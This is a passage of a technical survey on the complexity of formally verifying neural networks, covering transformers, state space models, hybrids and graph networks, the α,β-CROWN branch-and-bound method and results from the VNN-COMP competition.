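The extra difficulty comes from succinctness, meaning how small a description of a language can be. The stacked counter transformer has size polynomial in N, but the shortest input it accepts has more than $2^{2^N}$ symbols. If a finite automaton with s states accepts at least one input, it accepts one with fewer than s symbols, by the same argument about repeated states as for recurrent networks. An automaton equivalent to the transformer therefore needs more than $2^{2^N}$ states.

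A fixed-precision recurrent network for the same language needs more than $2^N$ bits of state, so it must be exponentially larger than the transformer. For N = 20, this is over a million bits, or more than 131,000 8-bit values. An equivalent LTL formula must also be exponentially larger. However, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer of polynomial size.

Researchers have verified recurrent networks by extracting a finite automaton and verifying that instead. This method is limited for transformers because, for some of them, every exact automaton is far too large to write down. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two unique-hard transformers accept the same inputs is also EXPSPACE-complete, while the same problem for two deterministic finite automata takes polynomial time.

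The transformers in these proofs are artificial, and Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce transformers this succinct. They suggest looking for restricted classes of transformers that cannot encode such large counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

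## State space models and their combination with attention

The recurrent networks described earlier apply ReLU inside the loop, so a computer has to process a sequence one step at a time. State space models move the nonlinearity out of the loop. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, define a layer by

$$h_t = \mathrm{gate}(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + \mathrm{inc}(x_t), \qquad z_t = \phi(h_t, x_t).$$

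Here $x_t$ is the vector at position t, $h_t$ is the state, gate($x_t$) is a matrix, and inc($x_t$) is a vector that the layer adds to the state. The feedforward map φ is a ReLU network that works on each position separately, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. The model accepts a sequence if its final output at the last position is exactly 1. Because the state changes only by linear maps, hardware can combine many steps at once, which makes training fast.

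Two kinds of gate are common. A constant gate is the same matrix for every input. An input-dependent diagonal gate, as in the model family Mamba, multiplies each coordinate of the state by its own factor, which can change from symbol to symbol. A layer with an input-dependent gate can keep its state while reading one symbol and erase it while reading another.

### Simulating a counter machine

Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is undecidable for state space models in exact arithmetic and at log precision. They use the same two-counter machines that make satisfiability undecidable for recurrent networks at log precision. The state space model reads a list of steps, each consisting of an action (add 1, subtract 1 or test for zero) and the machine state that follows it, and uses three layers to check whether the list is a correct run:

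1. The first layer adds up the +1s and −1s, so its state always holds the current counter values.
2. The second layer recovers the machine state before each step. Its feedforward map then checks that the program allows the step, that no counter is negative, and that a successful zero test occurs only at zero.
3. The third layer adds up the errors. The model accepts if there are none and the last machine state is the halting state.

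Suppose the list for one counter is add, add, subtract, test. The counter goes 1, 2, 1, 1, so the test is an error. With a second subtraction before the test, the counter is 0 and the list passes. The feedforward map can test an integer c for zero by computing

$$\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(c+1) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(c)),$$

which is 1 at c = 0 and 0 at every other integer.

To recover the previous machine state, the second layer uses one coordinate per machine state and the recurrence $h_t = h_{t-1}/4 + x_t$, where $x_t$ is 0 or 1. Together, the bits before the previous one contribute at most 1/12 to $h_t$. If the current bit is 0, $h_t$ is at most 1/12 when the previous bit is 0 and at least 1/4 when it is 1. If the current bit is 1, both ranges move up by 1. The feedforward map can recover the previous bit from $h_t$, and the gaps between the ranges leave room for rounding.

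The model accepts some list exactly when the machine halts. Log precision is again enough for the counters. All the gates in this proof are constant and diagonal, so the undecidability does not depend on gating.

### What happens without one of the parts

The proof uses the recurrence to count and the feedforward map to test for zero. Alsmann and Lange do not study models that lack one of these parts, but short arguments are enough to resolve most of those cases.

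Without the recurrence, every gate is zero and the last output depends only on the last symbol. A verifier can simply try each symbol.

Without the feedforward map, the model can only compute an affine function of its final state, and the answer depends on the gate. If a single layer just adds up its inputs, its output is a weighted count of the symbols. An algorithm can decide whether this count can equal 1 by solving a linear equation in non-negative whole numbers.

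The problem is harder if the gate can be any constant matrix $A$, even with only one kind of symbol. If nothing is added to the state, then $h_t = A^t h_0$, and satisfiability includes the Skolem problem of deciding whether a linear recurrence, like the one that generates the Fibonacci numbers, ever produces a zero. Mathematicians have looked for a general algorithm for this problem for decades without success.

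With input-dependent gates, satisfiability is undecidable in exact arithmetic even without the feedforward map. The updates in Bollig's domino proof for recurrent networks, such as 5/8 + p/8, have the form gate(x)·p + inc(x). A single layer with two coordinates can therefore encode the dominoes' top and bottom strings as the fractions p and q, and the output 1 + p − q is exactly 1 when the strings match. This argument requires unlimited digits, so it doesn't show whether satisfiability is also undecidable with log precision.

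### Bounded length and fixed precision

If the query gives a length limit in unary, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is NP-complete. The hardness proof uses the problem of choosing some of a list of numbers so that they add up to a target. The input sequence names the chosen numbers. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, it names the first and the third. One layer adds them up and counts how often each occurs, and the feedforward map checks the total and that no number occurs twice. (The actual proof handles several such sums at once.)

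The proof of membership in NP uses the accepted sequence as the certificate and assumes that a checker can run the model in polynomial time. This is true if the gates are constant or the model rounds its values, but it can fail in exact arithmetic with input-dependent gates. If the first layer doubles its state at every step, and each later layer multiplies its state by the output of the layer below, then twenty layers reading twenty symbols produce a number with about 69 billion binary digits.

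A fixed-precision state space model is a special case of a fixed-precision recurrent network, with a state made up of the states of all the model's layers. Satisfiability is therefore in PSPACE by the argument about repeated states, or in EXPSPACE if the number of bits is given in binary as part of the query.

For the matching lower bound, Alsmann and Lange translate formulas of linear temporal logic into state space models. The model reads the sequence backwards, so "until" becomes "since". For the formula "φ has held since ψ held", the layer computes

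$$u_t = \varphi_t\,u_{t-1} + \psi_t$$

and caps the result at 1, where $\varphi_t$ and $\psi_t$ are 1 if φ and ψ hold at position t and 0 otherwise. The factor $\varphi_t$ is a gate that depends on the input. The other operators need only constant gates, and six bits per value are enough for the whole translation. The following table gives the results of Alsmann and Lange.

| Restriction | Constant gates | Input-dependent diagonal gates |
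|---|---|---|
| None, or log precision | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | NP-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| Constant number of bits | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete (six bits or more) |
| Number of bits in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

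In exact arithmetic, the domino layer raises the lower bound to NEXP-hardness for models with input-dependent gates and a length limit written in binary, because exponentially many dominoes can encode an exponentially long computation.

### Does gating make verification harder?

For a constant or unary number of bits, the table has matching bounds for input-dependent gates but not for constant ones. Alsmann and Lange note that their PSPACE-hardness proof multiplies the state by a function of the input, and they leave open whether this is necessary.

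It isn't. Temporal logic is already hard without "until". According to *Modal Fragments* (2026), satisfiability over infinite sequences is NP-complete for formulas that use only "next", or only "eventually" and "always", but PSPACE-complete for formulas that combine "next" with "eventually". Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, show that constant gates can express the backward versions of these two operators at fixed precision. Neither work draws a conclusion about verification with constant gates, but a direct reduction does so for finite sequences:

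1. Take a Turing machine with m memory cells. The input lists its successive memory contents, each as a block of m symbols followed by a separator.
2. A chain of layers of the form $h_t = h_{t-1}/4 + x_t$ delays the sequence by up to m + 2 positions. Each position can then see the same cell and its two neighbours in the previous block.
3. A feedforward map checks that these three symbols lead to the current one under the machine's rules. A last layer adds up the errors and saturates.

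Similar checks cover the first block and the accepting state. The model needs only a few more than m layers and a constant number of bits, and all its gates are constant and diagonal. Satisfiability is therefore PSPACE-complete for constant gates too, if the number of bits is either a large enough constant or given in unary in the query. The difference between the columns came from the choice of proof, so it is not evidence that gating affects complexity.

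Gates affect which languages a model can recognise. Alsmann, Noori and Lange prove that no fixed-precision model with non-negative diagonal gates can check whether a sequence of a's has even length. As one of these models reads more a's, each coordinate of its first layer only rises or only falls until it stops changing, and then the later layers stop changing one after another. A constant gate that isn't diagonal can swap two coordinates at every step, which lets a model track whether the length is even.

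They also conjecture that no fixed-precision model with constant gates can tell whether the last symbol other than a was b, in sequences of a's, b's and c's. The state would have to survive every a but give way to every b and c, which seems to require an input-dependent gate. However, rounding can do this job. Take a six-bit format that contains the multiples of 0.25 from −8 to 7.75, saturates, and rounds to the nearest value, and let

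$$h_t = \tfrac34 h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad x_t = 7 \text{ for } b,\ -7 \text{ for } c,\ 0 \text{ for } a.$$

After the model reads b, the state is at least ¾ · (−8) + 7 = 1, and after it reads c, the state is at most −1.25. While the model reads a's, the state shrinks in magnitude but never reaches zero, because ¾ · 0.25 = 0.1875 rounds back to 0.25. The state is therefore positive exactly when the last symbol other than a was b. The conjecture fails for this arithmetic, though it might still hold if values round towards zero.

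### Hybrids can do more than their parts

A fixed-size state cannot store a long text. Attention can look up any earlier token, but it has to keep the whole text in memory and does more work per token as the text grows. Hybrid models interleave recurrent and attention layers. Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, has three recurrent layers before each attention layer. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmo Hybrid* that the model matched the accuracy of a comparable transformer on a standard knowledge test after training on 49% fewer tokens. Qwen3-Next also alternates runs of recurrent layers with attention layers.

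The recurrent layers in both models are of a type called Gated DeltaNet. In Olmo Hybrid, the state of such a layer is a matrix S with the update

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top,$$

where the numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ and the vectors $k_t$ and $v_t$ depend on the input, and $k_t$ has length 1. The gate is therefore neither constant nor diagonal, so these layers belong to neither column of the table above. If $k_t = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$ and both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are close to 1, the gate is approximately

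$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps two columns of the state. Qwen3-Next leaves out the factor 2, and its gates cannot perform such swaps.

Merrill and colleagues use swaps in a task called state-based recall. A program contains a long list of bits and five variables that hold positions in the list. The program swaps the values of pairs of variables many times, and the task is to find the bit at the position that the first variable, a, holds at the end. For example, if a is 36 and c is 12, and the program swaps them once, the answer is the bit at position 12.

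A hybrid can carry out the swaps in its recurrent layers and then use attention to look up the bit, or it can look up all five bits first and swap those. Merrill and colleagues prove that neither part can solve the task alone when the number of bits per value grows only logarithmically with input length. A recurrent model would have to store the entire list in its state before the required bit is determined. For transformers, the proof assumes that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits able to count can solve, including everything such a transformer can compute in one pass. NC¹ allows logarithmic depth, and tracking swaps of five objects is among its hardest problems.

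Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proves a similar separation without relying on an unproved assumption. The input is n bits followed by a marker for one position. The model must determine whether the bit at that position differs from the parity of the whole string, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise. For the string 1011 and position 2, the bit is 0 and the parity is 1, so the answer is yes.

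| Model | What it needs for this task |
|---|---|
| Hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers | No scratchpad |
| Attention only, with fixed depth | A scratchpad that grows at least like some fixed power of the input length |
| Gated DeltaNet only | At least n − 1 bits of state, whatever the length of the scratchpad |

The scratchpad is the tokens a model writes before its answer. Stored values have a constant number of bits, but some sums may use more during computation, and the width of the hybrid and attention-only models grows logarithmically with the input length. The bound of n − 1 bits holds because the recurrent model finishes reading the string before it sees the marker, so its state must hold enough information to answer any of the n possible questions. The answers to all n questions determine the string, except that when n is odd, flipping every bit of the string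 gives the same answers. The hybrid uses gates like those of Qwen3-Next, and the task presents each bit twice so that these gates can compute the parity without swaps.

In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) compare how much memory models need. In one of their tasks, the most recent number in the text gives how far back the answer is. The recurrent layer stores the number, and attention retrieves the token. Their small hybrids need less working memory than a pure transformer, whose attention windows must together reach back to the number. The result concerns the amount of memory needed and does not rule out a transformer with unlimited windows. In experiments, trained hybrids also outperformed pure models with up to six times as many parameters.

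### Limits of recurrent layers

Adding recurrent layers cannot always make up for missing attention layers. One task that shows this is function composition, in which the input contains tables of functions and the model has to look up a value in one table, use the result to look up a value in the next, and so on. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, study a version with L such steps. A small transformer with L + 1 attention layers can solve it. A hybrid with L − 1 attention layers cannot, even if $2^{3L^2}$ recurrent layers follow each of them, unless the product of its heads, head dimension and bits per value exceeds

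$$n^{1/2^{4L+2}},$$

where n is the length of the input. For L = 2 this is $n^{1/1024}$, which is about 1.01 for a million tokens. The theorem therefore describes what happens as inputs grow without limit and says nothing about models at realistic lengths.

Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, give a bound that grows much faster. They consider a single block with one attention layer and any number of recurrent layers before and after it. For the block to compose two functions with n values each, its width times its bits per value times one more than the number of recurrent layers after attention must be at least of order √n. A width of 1,000 and 16 bits per value already give a product of 16,000, the square root of 256 million, so large models can still exceed this bound. But in experiments with small models,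 the existing kinds of hybrid did poorly at composing even two functions. Eitan and colleagues propose a block whose later layers follow chains of lookups in the attention layer's memory, and prove that one such block with m lookups can compose m functions.

### What is known about verifying hybrids

There appears to be no published complexity result about verifying hybrids, but some lower bounds for models with only one kind of layer also apply to them. Each layer of a typical hybrid adds its output to its input, so a layer whose output weights are zero has no effect. If all layers of one kind have zero output weights, the hybrid is equivalent to a model with only the other kind. A verifier for all hybrids of a certain type would therefore also verify the equivalent pure models, so it cannot be faster than the best verifier for those models.

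The imitation has to include every feature the hardness proof uses. The counter proof needs a gate of exactly 1, because a smaller gate makes the counts shrink. In Olmo Hybrid, $\alpha_t$ is always below 1, so that proof doesn't apply directly. Its attention layers make satisfiability undecidable instead. Yang and colleagues proved undecidability for two-layer transformers with causal masking, no positional encoding, and logarithmically many bits inside attention, and the released version of Olmo Hybrid also has no positional encoding. The tiling proof by Sälzer and colleagues already implies undecidability at log precision for hybrids whose attention averages over the whole input and has rich positional encodings.

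With fixed precision, the PSPACE-hardness proof for constant gates carries over to Gated DeltaNet layers like those of Olmo Hybrid. Along a fixed direction $k_t$, the update multiplies the state by $\alpha_t(1 - 2\beta_t)$. Setting $\alpha_t = 1/2$ and $\beta_t = 1/4$ makes this factor 1/4, which gives the delay layers. Another layer can store an error by multiplying its state by 3/4 and relying on rounding to the nearest value, as in the example with a, b and c. If the attention layers can find the nearest match, as some unique-hard heads can, satisfiability for the hybrids is EXPSPACE-hard.

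Upper bounds don't combine as easily. The PSPACE algorithm for state space models discards each symbol after updating the state, but an attention layer may use that symbol later. If the model has causal masking and no positional encoding, and rounds after every operation in a fixed order, a search can keep running attention sums for every possible query vector. There are exponentially many such vectors, so satisfiability for these hybrids is in EXPSPACE and therefore decidable. If the sequence length has a limit written in unary, satisfiability is in NP, because the accepted sequence is again a certificate.

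The theorems about expressive power don't show that hybrids are harder to verify than their parts. They concern what a model can compute from a given input, whereas satisfiability is about whether a suitable input exists. Satisfiability is trivial for a hybrid that solves state-based recall, because any list that contains only 1s gives the output 1. Fixed-precision recurrent networks are more expressive than masked unique-hard transformers, yet they are easier to verify. A proof that hybrids are harder to verify than both of their parts would need a reduction that uses recurrence and attention together.

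## Which features cause hardness alone and which only together

The table below lists the main results for feedforward networks and sequence models. For recurrent networks with a step limit, the query is whether some state in a starting region reaches a target region. "Averaging" covers softmax and average-hard attention.

| Architecture | Precision | Limit on length or steps | Specification | Complexity |
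|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine feedforward | Exact | n/a | Linear | P |
| ReLU feedforward | Exact | n/a | Linear | NP-complete |
| ReLU feedforward, fixed number of inputs and layers | Exact | n/a | Linear | P |
| Sigmoid feedforward | Exact | n/a | Linear | NP-hard; decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
| Sigmoid feedforward | Exact | n/a | Linear with a tolerance | NP-complete |
| ReLU feedforward | Fixed, width built in | n/a | Linear or bit-vector | NP-complete |
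| ReLU feedforward | Fixed, width supplied in binary | n/a | Bit-vector | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| ReLU recurrent | Exact | Unary | Linear | NP-complete |
| ReLU recurrent | Exact | Binary | Linear | NEXP-complete |
| ReLU recurrent | Exact or log | None | Satisfiability | Undecidable |
| ReLU recurrent | Fixed | None | Satisfiability | PSPACE-complete |
| State space model | Exact or log | None | Satisfiability | Undecidable |
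| State space model | Fixed | None | Satisfiability | PSPACE-complete |
| Transformer, averaging | Exact or log | None | Satisfiability | Undecidable |
| Transformer, averaging, no positional encoding | Fixed | None | Satisfiability | In NEXP |
| Transformer, averaging, with order information | Log | Unary | Satisfiability | NP-complete |
| Transformer, unique-hard, nearest match | Fixed or exact | None | Satisfiability | EXPSPACE-complete |

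### Features that are enough on their own

Adding ReLU to an affine network, with everything else unchanged, moves the verification query from P to NP-complete. A linear program can join conditions by "and" but not by "or". ReLU introduces "or" conditions because each neuron is either on or off.

Attention can make verification hard without any ReLU. Feng and Stiller prove that, for prompts of limited length, certification is coNP-complete for attention layers with no feedforward part, as long as there are two heads or two layers. For state space layers with input-dependent gates, satisfiability is undecidable even without an activation function, given exact arithmetic and no length limit.

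Whether a feature causes hardness alone depends on the starting point. Adding ReLU to affine networks of unlimited size makes the query NP-complete, but the query stays in P if the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed. Starting from affine networks with both numbers fixed, one can add ReLU or remove the size limit and still have a polynomial algorithm, but making both changes causes NP-hardness.

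### Length, precision and specification

For ReLU recurrent networks, all four combinations of length and precision have an answer:

| | Length limit in unary | No length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed precision | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact or log precision | NP-complete | Undecidable |

Growing precision makes no difference while the length is limited, and verification becomes undecidable only when neither length nor precision is limited. Averaging transformers and the state space models of Alsmann and Lange follow the same pattern.

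Removing both limits does not always make satisfiability undecidable. For transformers with unique-hard attention, it stays in EXPSPACE because their attention only copies vectors. Satisfiability can become undecidable only if the network uses the extra precision, for example to store a count or an average that depends on the whole input.

Using extra precision briefly is enough to make verification undecidable, as in the transformers of Yang and colleagues, which have extra bits only inside attention. Rounding a sum afterwards therefore does not restore decidability if the sum was computed exactly.

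Specifications can also interact with precision. In the classification by Alsmann and colleagues, verification of quantised feedforward networks is in NP unless it combines bit-vector specifications with a bit width written in binary. However, the proof for linear specifications with a binary bit width has a gap.

### Selecting positions by content

At fixed precision, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for recurrent networks and EXPSPACE-complete for transformers whose attention heads find the nearest match. These architectures differ in more than attention, so the comparison does not show that attention causes the increase. Adding such heads to a recurrent network is a cleaner test, and it makes satisfiability EXPSPACE-hard, a proven increase over PSPACE.

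Some heads that look up positions by content are not known to raise the complexity. If all heads find the farthest match, satisfiability is in NEXP, and nobody has proved that NEXP is larger than PSPACE. With a unary length limit, the difference disappears because the problem is in NP for both architectures.

### A test on graph neural networks

These patterns can also be tested on graph neural networks, whose inputs are graphs such as molecules or social networks. Every vertex has a vector. For each vertex, a layer adds up the neighbours' vectors and passes the sum, along with the vertex's own vector, through a feedforward network. Some graph networks also have a global readout, which gives every vertex the sum of all the vectors in the graph. A property to verify might be that a bot detector flags every account whose friends together send more than 1,000 messages a minute. The satisfiability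 problem is to decide whether the network accepts some vertex of some graph of any size.

Results from three papers fill in all four combinations of precision and readout for ReLU networks in which information travels along edges in one direction only:

| | Neighbours only | With global readout |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed precision | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Exact arithmetic | NEXP-complete | Undecidable |

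The upper-left result comes from *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, which proves hardness even for three-bit numbers. In a network with L layers, only vertices within L steps of a vertex can affect its output. A program can guess one neighbour at a time, add its value to a running sum, and discard that neighbour's branch before guessing the next, so it never has to store more than one branch.

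This method doesn't work with a global readout, because every vertex contributes to a total that every other vertex receives. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, instead sort the vertices into types. Two vertices have the same type if every part of the computation gives the same value at both. With n bits per value and s parts, there are at most $2^{ns}$ types (about $10^{24}$ for n = 8 and s = 10). Their algorithm guesses how many vertices of each type the graph contains and checks the sums in exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP. The algorithm adds equal values in groups, which is valid in some fixed-point formats but not in floating point.

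The readout hardly affects the amount of computation needed to run a network, since an ordinary layer can simulate it if the graph has a second set of edges joining every pair of vertices. But a verifier has to search through all graphs, including those without these edges, as Chernobrovkin and colleagues point out. The amount of computation a feature requires is therefore a poor predictor of how much harder it makes verification.

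The two exact results are in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024). The paper varies the activation, the readout and the direction of the edges within a single framework. Truncated ReLU is a ReLU whose output cannot exceed 1.

| Exact arithmetic | Neighbours only, one direction | Neighbours only, both directions | Readout, one direction | Readout, both directions |
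|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Open | Undecidable |
| ReLU | NEXP-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Without a readout, ordinary ReLU and two-way edges each leave the problem decidable, but together they make it undecidable.

In graph neural networks with truncated ReLU and rational weights, only finitely many values can occur, even in exact arithmetic. For example, if a layer sums multiples of 1/k, the truncated result is one of the k + 1 multiples from 0 to 1. Yet satisfiability is undecidable if the networks have a readout and two-way edges. The sum is exact before truncation, so a vertex can test whether the counts a and b of two kinds of vertices are equal. It computes the truncated values of 1 + a − b and 1 + b − a, which are both 1 only if a = b. The same effect occurs in transformers that have extra bits only inside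 attention.

Chernobrovkin and colleagues partly fill in the open entry by proving that the problem is NEXP-complete for integer weights. The adjacent undecidability result also seems to need only integer weights, since it relies on comparing counts with integer coefficients. If so, readout and two-way edges also interact, at least for integer weights.

Limiting the size of the graph has the same effect as limiting the length of a sequence. For fixed precision with a readout, bounding the number of vertices makes satisfiability NP-complete. Without a readout, it is enough to fix the number of layers and give the maximum number of neighbours in unary, and certification is then in coNP. A carbon atom has at most four neighbours, so the output of a three-layer network at one atom of a molecule depends on at most 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 vertices, counting repeats.

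### The property matters too

All these results concern whether some input leads to a certain output. Wurm's 2026 classification of security questions covers other properties. Linear conditions joined by "and" and "or" can express the network's whole computation in a formula about as long as the network's description. Eduardo Sontag's 1985 theorem then gives an upper bound on the question's complexity, which depends on how often the question alternates between "there is" and "for all". A question with only "there is" is in NP, and one with only "for all" is in coNP. A question of the form "there is … such that for all …" is in the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which includes both NP and coNP and lies within PSPACE. A question of the form "for all … there is …" is in $\Pi_2^P$.

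| Question about a ReLU network | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is the output independent of the secret inputs? | coNP-complete |
| Does raising a certain input never lower the output? | coNP-complete |
| Are all inputs that lead to a given output range close together? | coNP-complete |
| Is there a patch that forces a chosen label on every image? | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Can a small change alter the label of every allowed input? | In $\Pi_2^P$ |
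| Can weights within their tolerances, with some allowed input, give a bad output? | ∃ℝ-complete |

The patch in the fourth row is a backdoor trigger, a small group of pixels with fixed values that an attacker can place on any image. An ordinary verifier can check a single patch, but there are about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ possible patches of nine pixels if each pixel can take 256 values. Wurm shows that polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier cannot replace this search unless $\Sigma_2^P$ equals a smaller class, which theorists consider unlikely.

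The trigger question interacts with ReLU:

| | Do all allowed inputs get the right label? | Does some patch force a chosen label? |
|---|---|---|
| Affine network | P | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

Wurm does not discuss triggers in affine networks, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because linear programs can check a given patch by finding the worst image for each competing label. It is NP-hard because deciding whether black and white pixels can satisfy a list of linear inequalities is already NP-complete.

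Allowing continuous pixel values can change whether a trigger exists. Suppose the patch is a single pixel u, and the network outputs the target label when |2u − 1| is below 1/2. Neither black (0) nor white (1) is a trigger, but grey (1/2) is. A search over continuous values can therefore find a backdoor that no patch can activate if pixels must be black or white. The continuous version is in $\Sigma_2^P$, but nobody knows whether it is complete for that class.

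The last question in the table of properties is hard even if every neuron computes the identity, so uncertain weights alone make it hard. However, Wurm's proof requires a stored weight to be used on two connections, as in a convolutional layer. One connection multiplies by the weight, and the other passes the weight's value to the output, where the specification can compare it with another value. Whether the problem is still ∃ℝ-hard when each weight is used on only one connection is open.

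### Are the results comparable?

No study varies all of these features together. The best evidence for interactions comes from papers that vary two or three features while keeping the definitions fixed, as Benedikt and colleagues do. The table on precision and readout is weaker evidence because its rows come from different papers. For example, the exact networks allow only 0 and 1 as vertex labels, while the quantised ones allow any representable number. This difference cannot explain why verification is decidable for quantised networks with a readout, because the algorithm for these networks can leave out the types with other labels.

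Papers also measure the size of a problem differently. Alsmann and Lange add up the number of symbols, layers and vector coordinates, and assume that the full description of the model is at most polynomially longer. Alsmann and colleagues count the digits of every weight. These choices don't change the complexity class as long as each measure is at most polynomially larger than the other, but writing a bit width in binary instead of unary can. Verifying quantised graph networks is PSPACE-complete when the width is in unary. Verifying quantised feedforward networks is PSPACE-hard when the width is in binary, but only NP-complete when it is in unary, so the two PSPACE results do not mean that the problems are equally hard.

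Acceptance rules differ as well. A state space model accepts if its output y is exactly 1, while other models accept if the output reaches a threshold. In exact arithmetic, ReLU neurons can convert one rule into the other:

- y ≥ 1 holds exactly when y − relu(y − 1) = 1.
- y = 1 holds exactly when 1 − relu(y − 1) − relu(1 − y) ≥ 1.

The rule can matter when no feedforward layer follows the last attention layer, or when the activations are smooth. For sigmoid networks, the problem is NP-complete if a tolerance is allowed and may be undecidable otherwise.

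Simplified attention is a more serious limitation. The undecidability result based on token counts covers softmax, but the EXPSPACE-hardness result depends on attention heads that find the nearest match. The rise from PSPACE to EXPSPACE is therefore proven only for unique-hard attention and remains a possibility for deployed transformers.

Finally, some increases in complexity come from how compactly the problem is written. Recurrent verification rises from NP-complete to NEXP-complete when the step limit is written in binary instead of unary, even though the network is the same. The person who poses the query can avoid this rise by choosing a smaller limit. A small transformer can also do the work of an enormous automaton, but an auditor who receives the transformer has no shortcut for analyzing that automaton. Undecidability does not depend on compactness. If a program can translate between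 two ways of writing the problem, either both versions are decidable or neither is, so a combination of features that makes verification undecidable in one version also does so in the other.

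## What current verifiers can check

Networks trained on images or sensor readings may be much easier to verify than the artificial ones in the hardness proofs, and running verifiers on them can test this. The verifier α,β-CROWN has won the field's yearly competition every time since 2021. It uses branch and bound, which computes a bound on the network's output and, if the bound is too loose to settle the query, splits the query into smaller ones.

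### Branch and bound

This small network has one input x between 0 and 3:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-2).$$

The network's output rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and reaches 1 again at x = 3. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The method that uses the least computation tracks an interval for each neuron. The first term is at most 3, the second at most 0 and the third at most 2, so the output is at most 5. This bound is far too loose, because no single x makes all three terms that large.

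Linear relaxation also keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. A neuron is undecided if its sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the two straight lines that enclose such a ReLU:

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),$$

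where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the first neuron is always on and the other two are undecided. For the third, z = x − 2 runs from −2 to 1, so its upper line is x/3. The second has a negative weight, so an upper bound on the output needs its lower line, λ(x − 1). Together they give

$$f(x) \le x - 2\lambda(x-1) + \tfrac23 x = \left(\tfrac53 - 2\lambda\right)x + 2\lambda.$$

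With λ = 5/6, x cancels and the bound is 5/3, or about 1.67. In α,β-CROWN these slopes are the α, and the verifier improves them by gradient steps. Here no slope gives a bound below 5/3, so the verifier splits on the third neuron:

- If the neuron is off, x is at most 2 and f(x) = x − 2 relu(x − 1). Relaxing the second neuron with λ = 1/2 gives a bound of 1.
- If the neuron is on, x is at least 2, the second neuron is on too, and f(x) = x − 2, which is at most 1.

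Both bounds are below 1.5, which completes the proof.

Now take two copies of this network with separate inputs, add their outputs, and try to prove that the sum never exceeds 2.5.

| Copies split | Subproblems | Upper bound in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.33 |
| One | 2 | 2.67 |
| Both | 4 | 2 |

With k copies and a limit of k + 0.5, the verifier has to split every copy in every branch, which produces $2^k$ subproblems, or about a billion for thirty copies. A person could check the copies one at a time, but the neurons of a real network mix their inputs. The margin between the limit and the true maximum matters as much as the number of undecided neurons. The output of thirty copies never exceeds 30, and proving a limit of 50 takes no splits. Proving a limit of 40 takes 15 splits along each branch, or 32,768 subproblems.

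In the example, fixing a neuron also narrows the range of x. With many inputs, a condition such as z ≥ 0 cuts the box of allowed inputs at an angle, and according to *Closing the Loop* (2026), simple bound propagation cannot use it. α,β-CROWN uses the condition through its parameter β. Wherever z ≥ 0, f is at most f + βz for any β ≥ 0, so the maximum of f + βz over the whole box is an upper bound on f there, and the verifier looks for the β that makes this bound smallest. If the network has few inputs, the verifier can split the box itself into smaller boxes. A GPU can process tens of thousands of these at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

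α,β-CROWN first searches for a bad input by gradient steps. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested it on image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters. This search found a bad input in every instance that had one, so the verifier used splitting only on instances that had none.

### The yearly competition

In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), tools answer queries about networks that researchers and companies submit. Each query has a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. Each tool runs on a rented cloud machine with at most one GPU. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

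Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track, or 95%. Excluding 1,080 queries about very small sentence classifiers, it solved 92%. The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results from both tracks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | Solved |
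|---|---|---|---|---|
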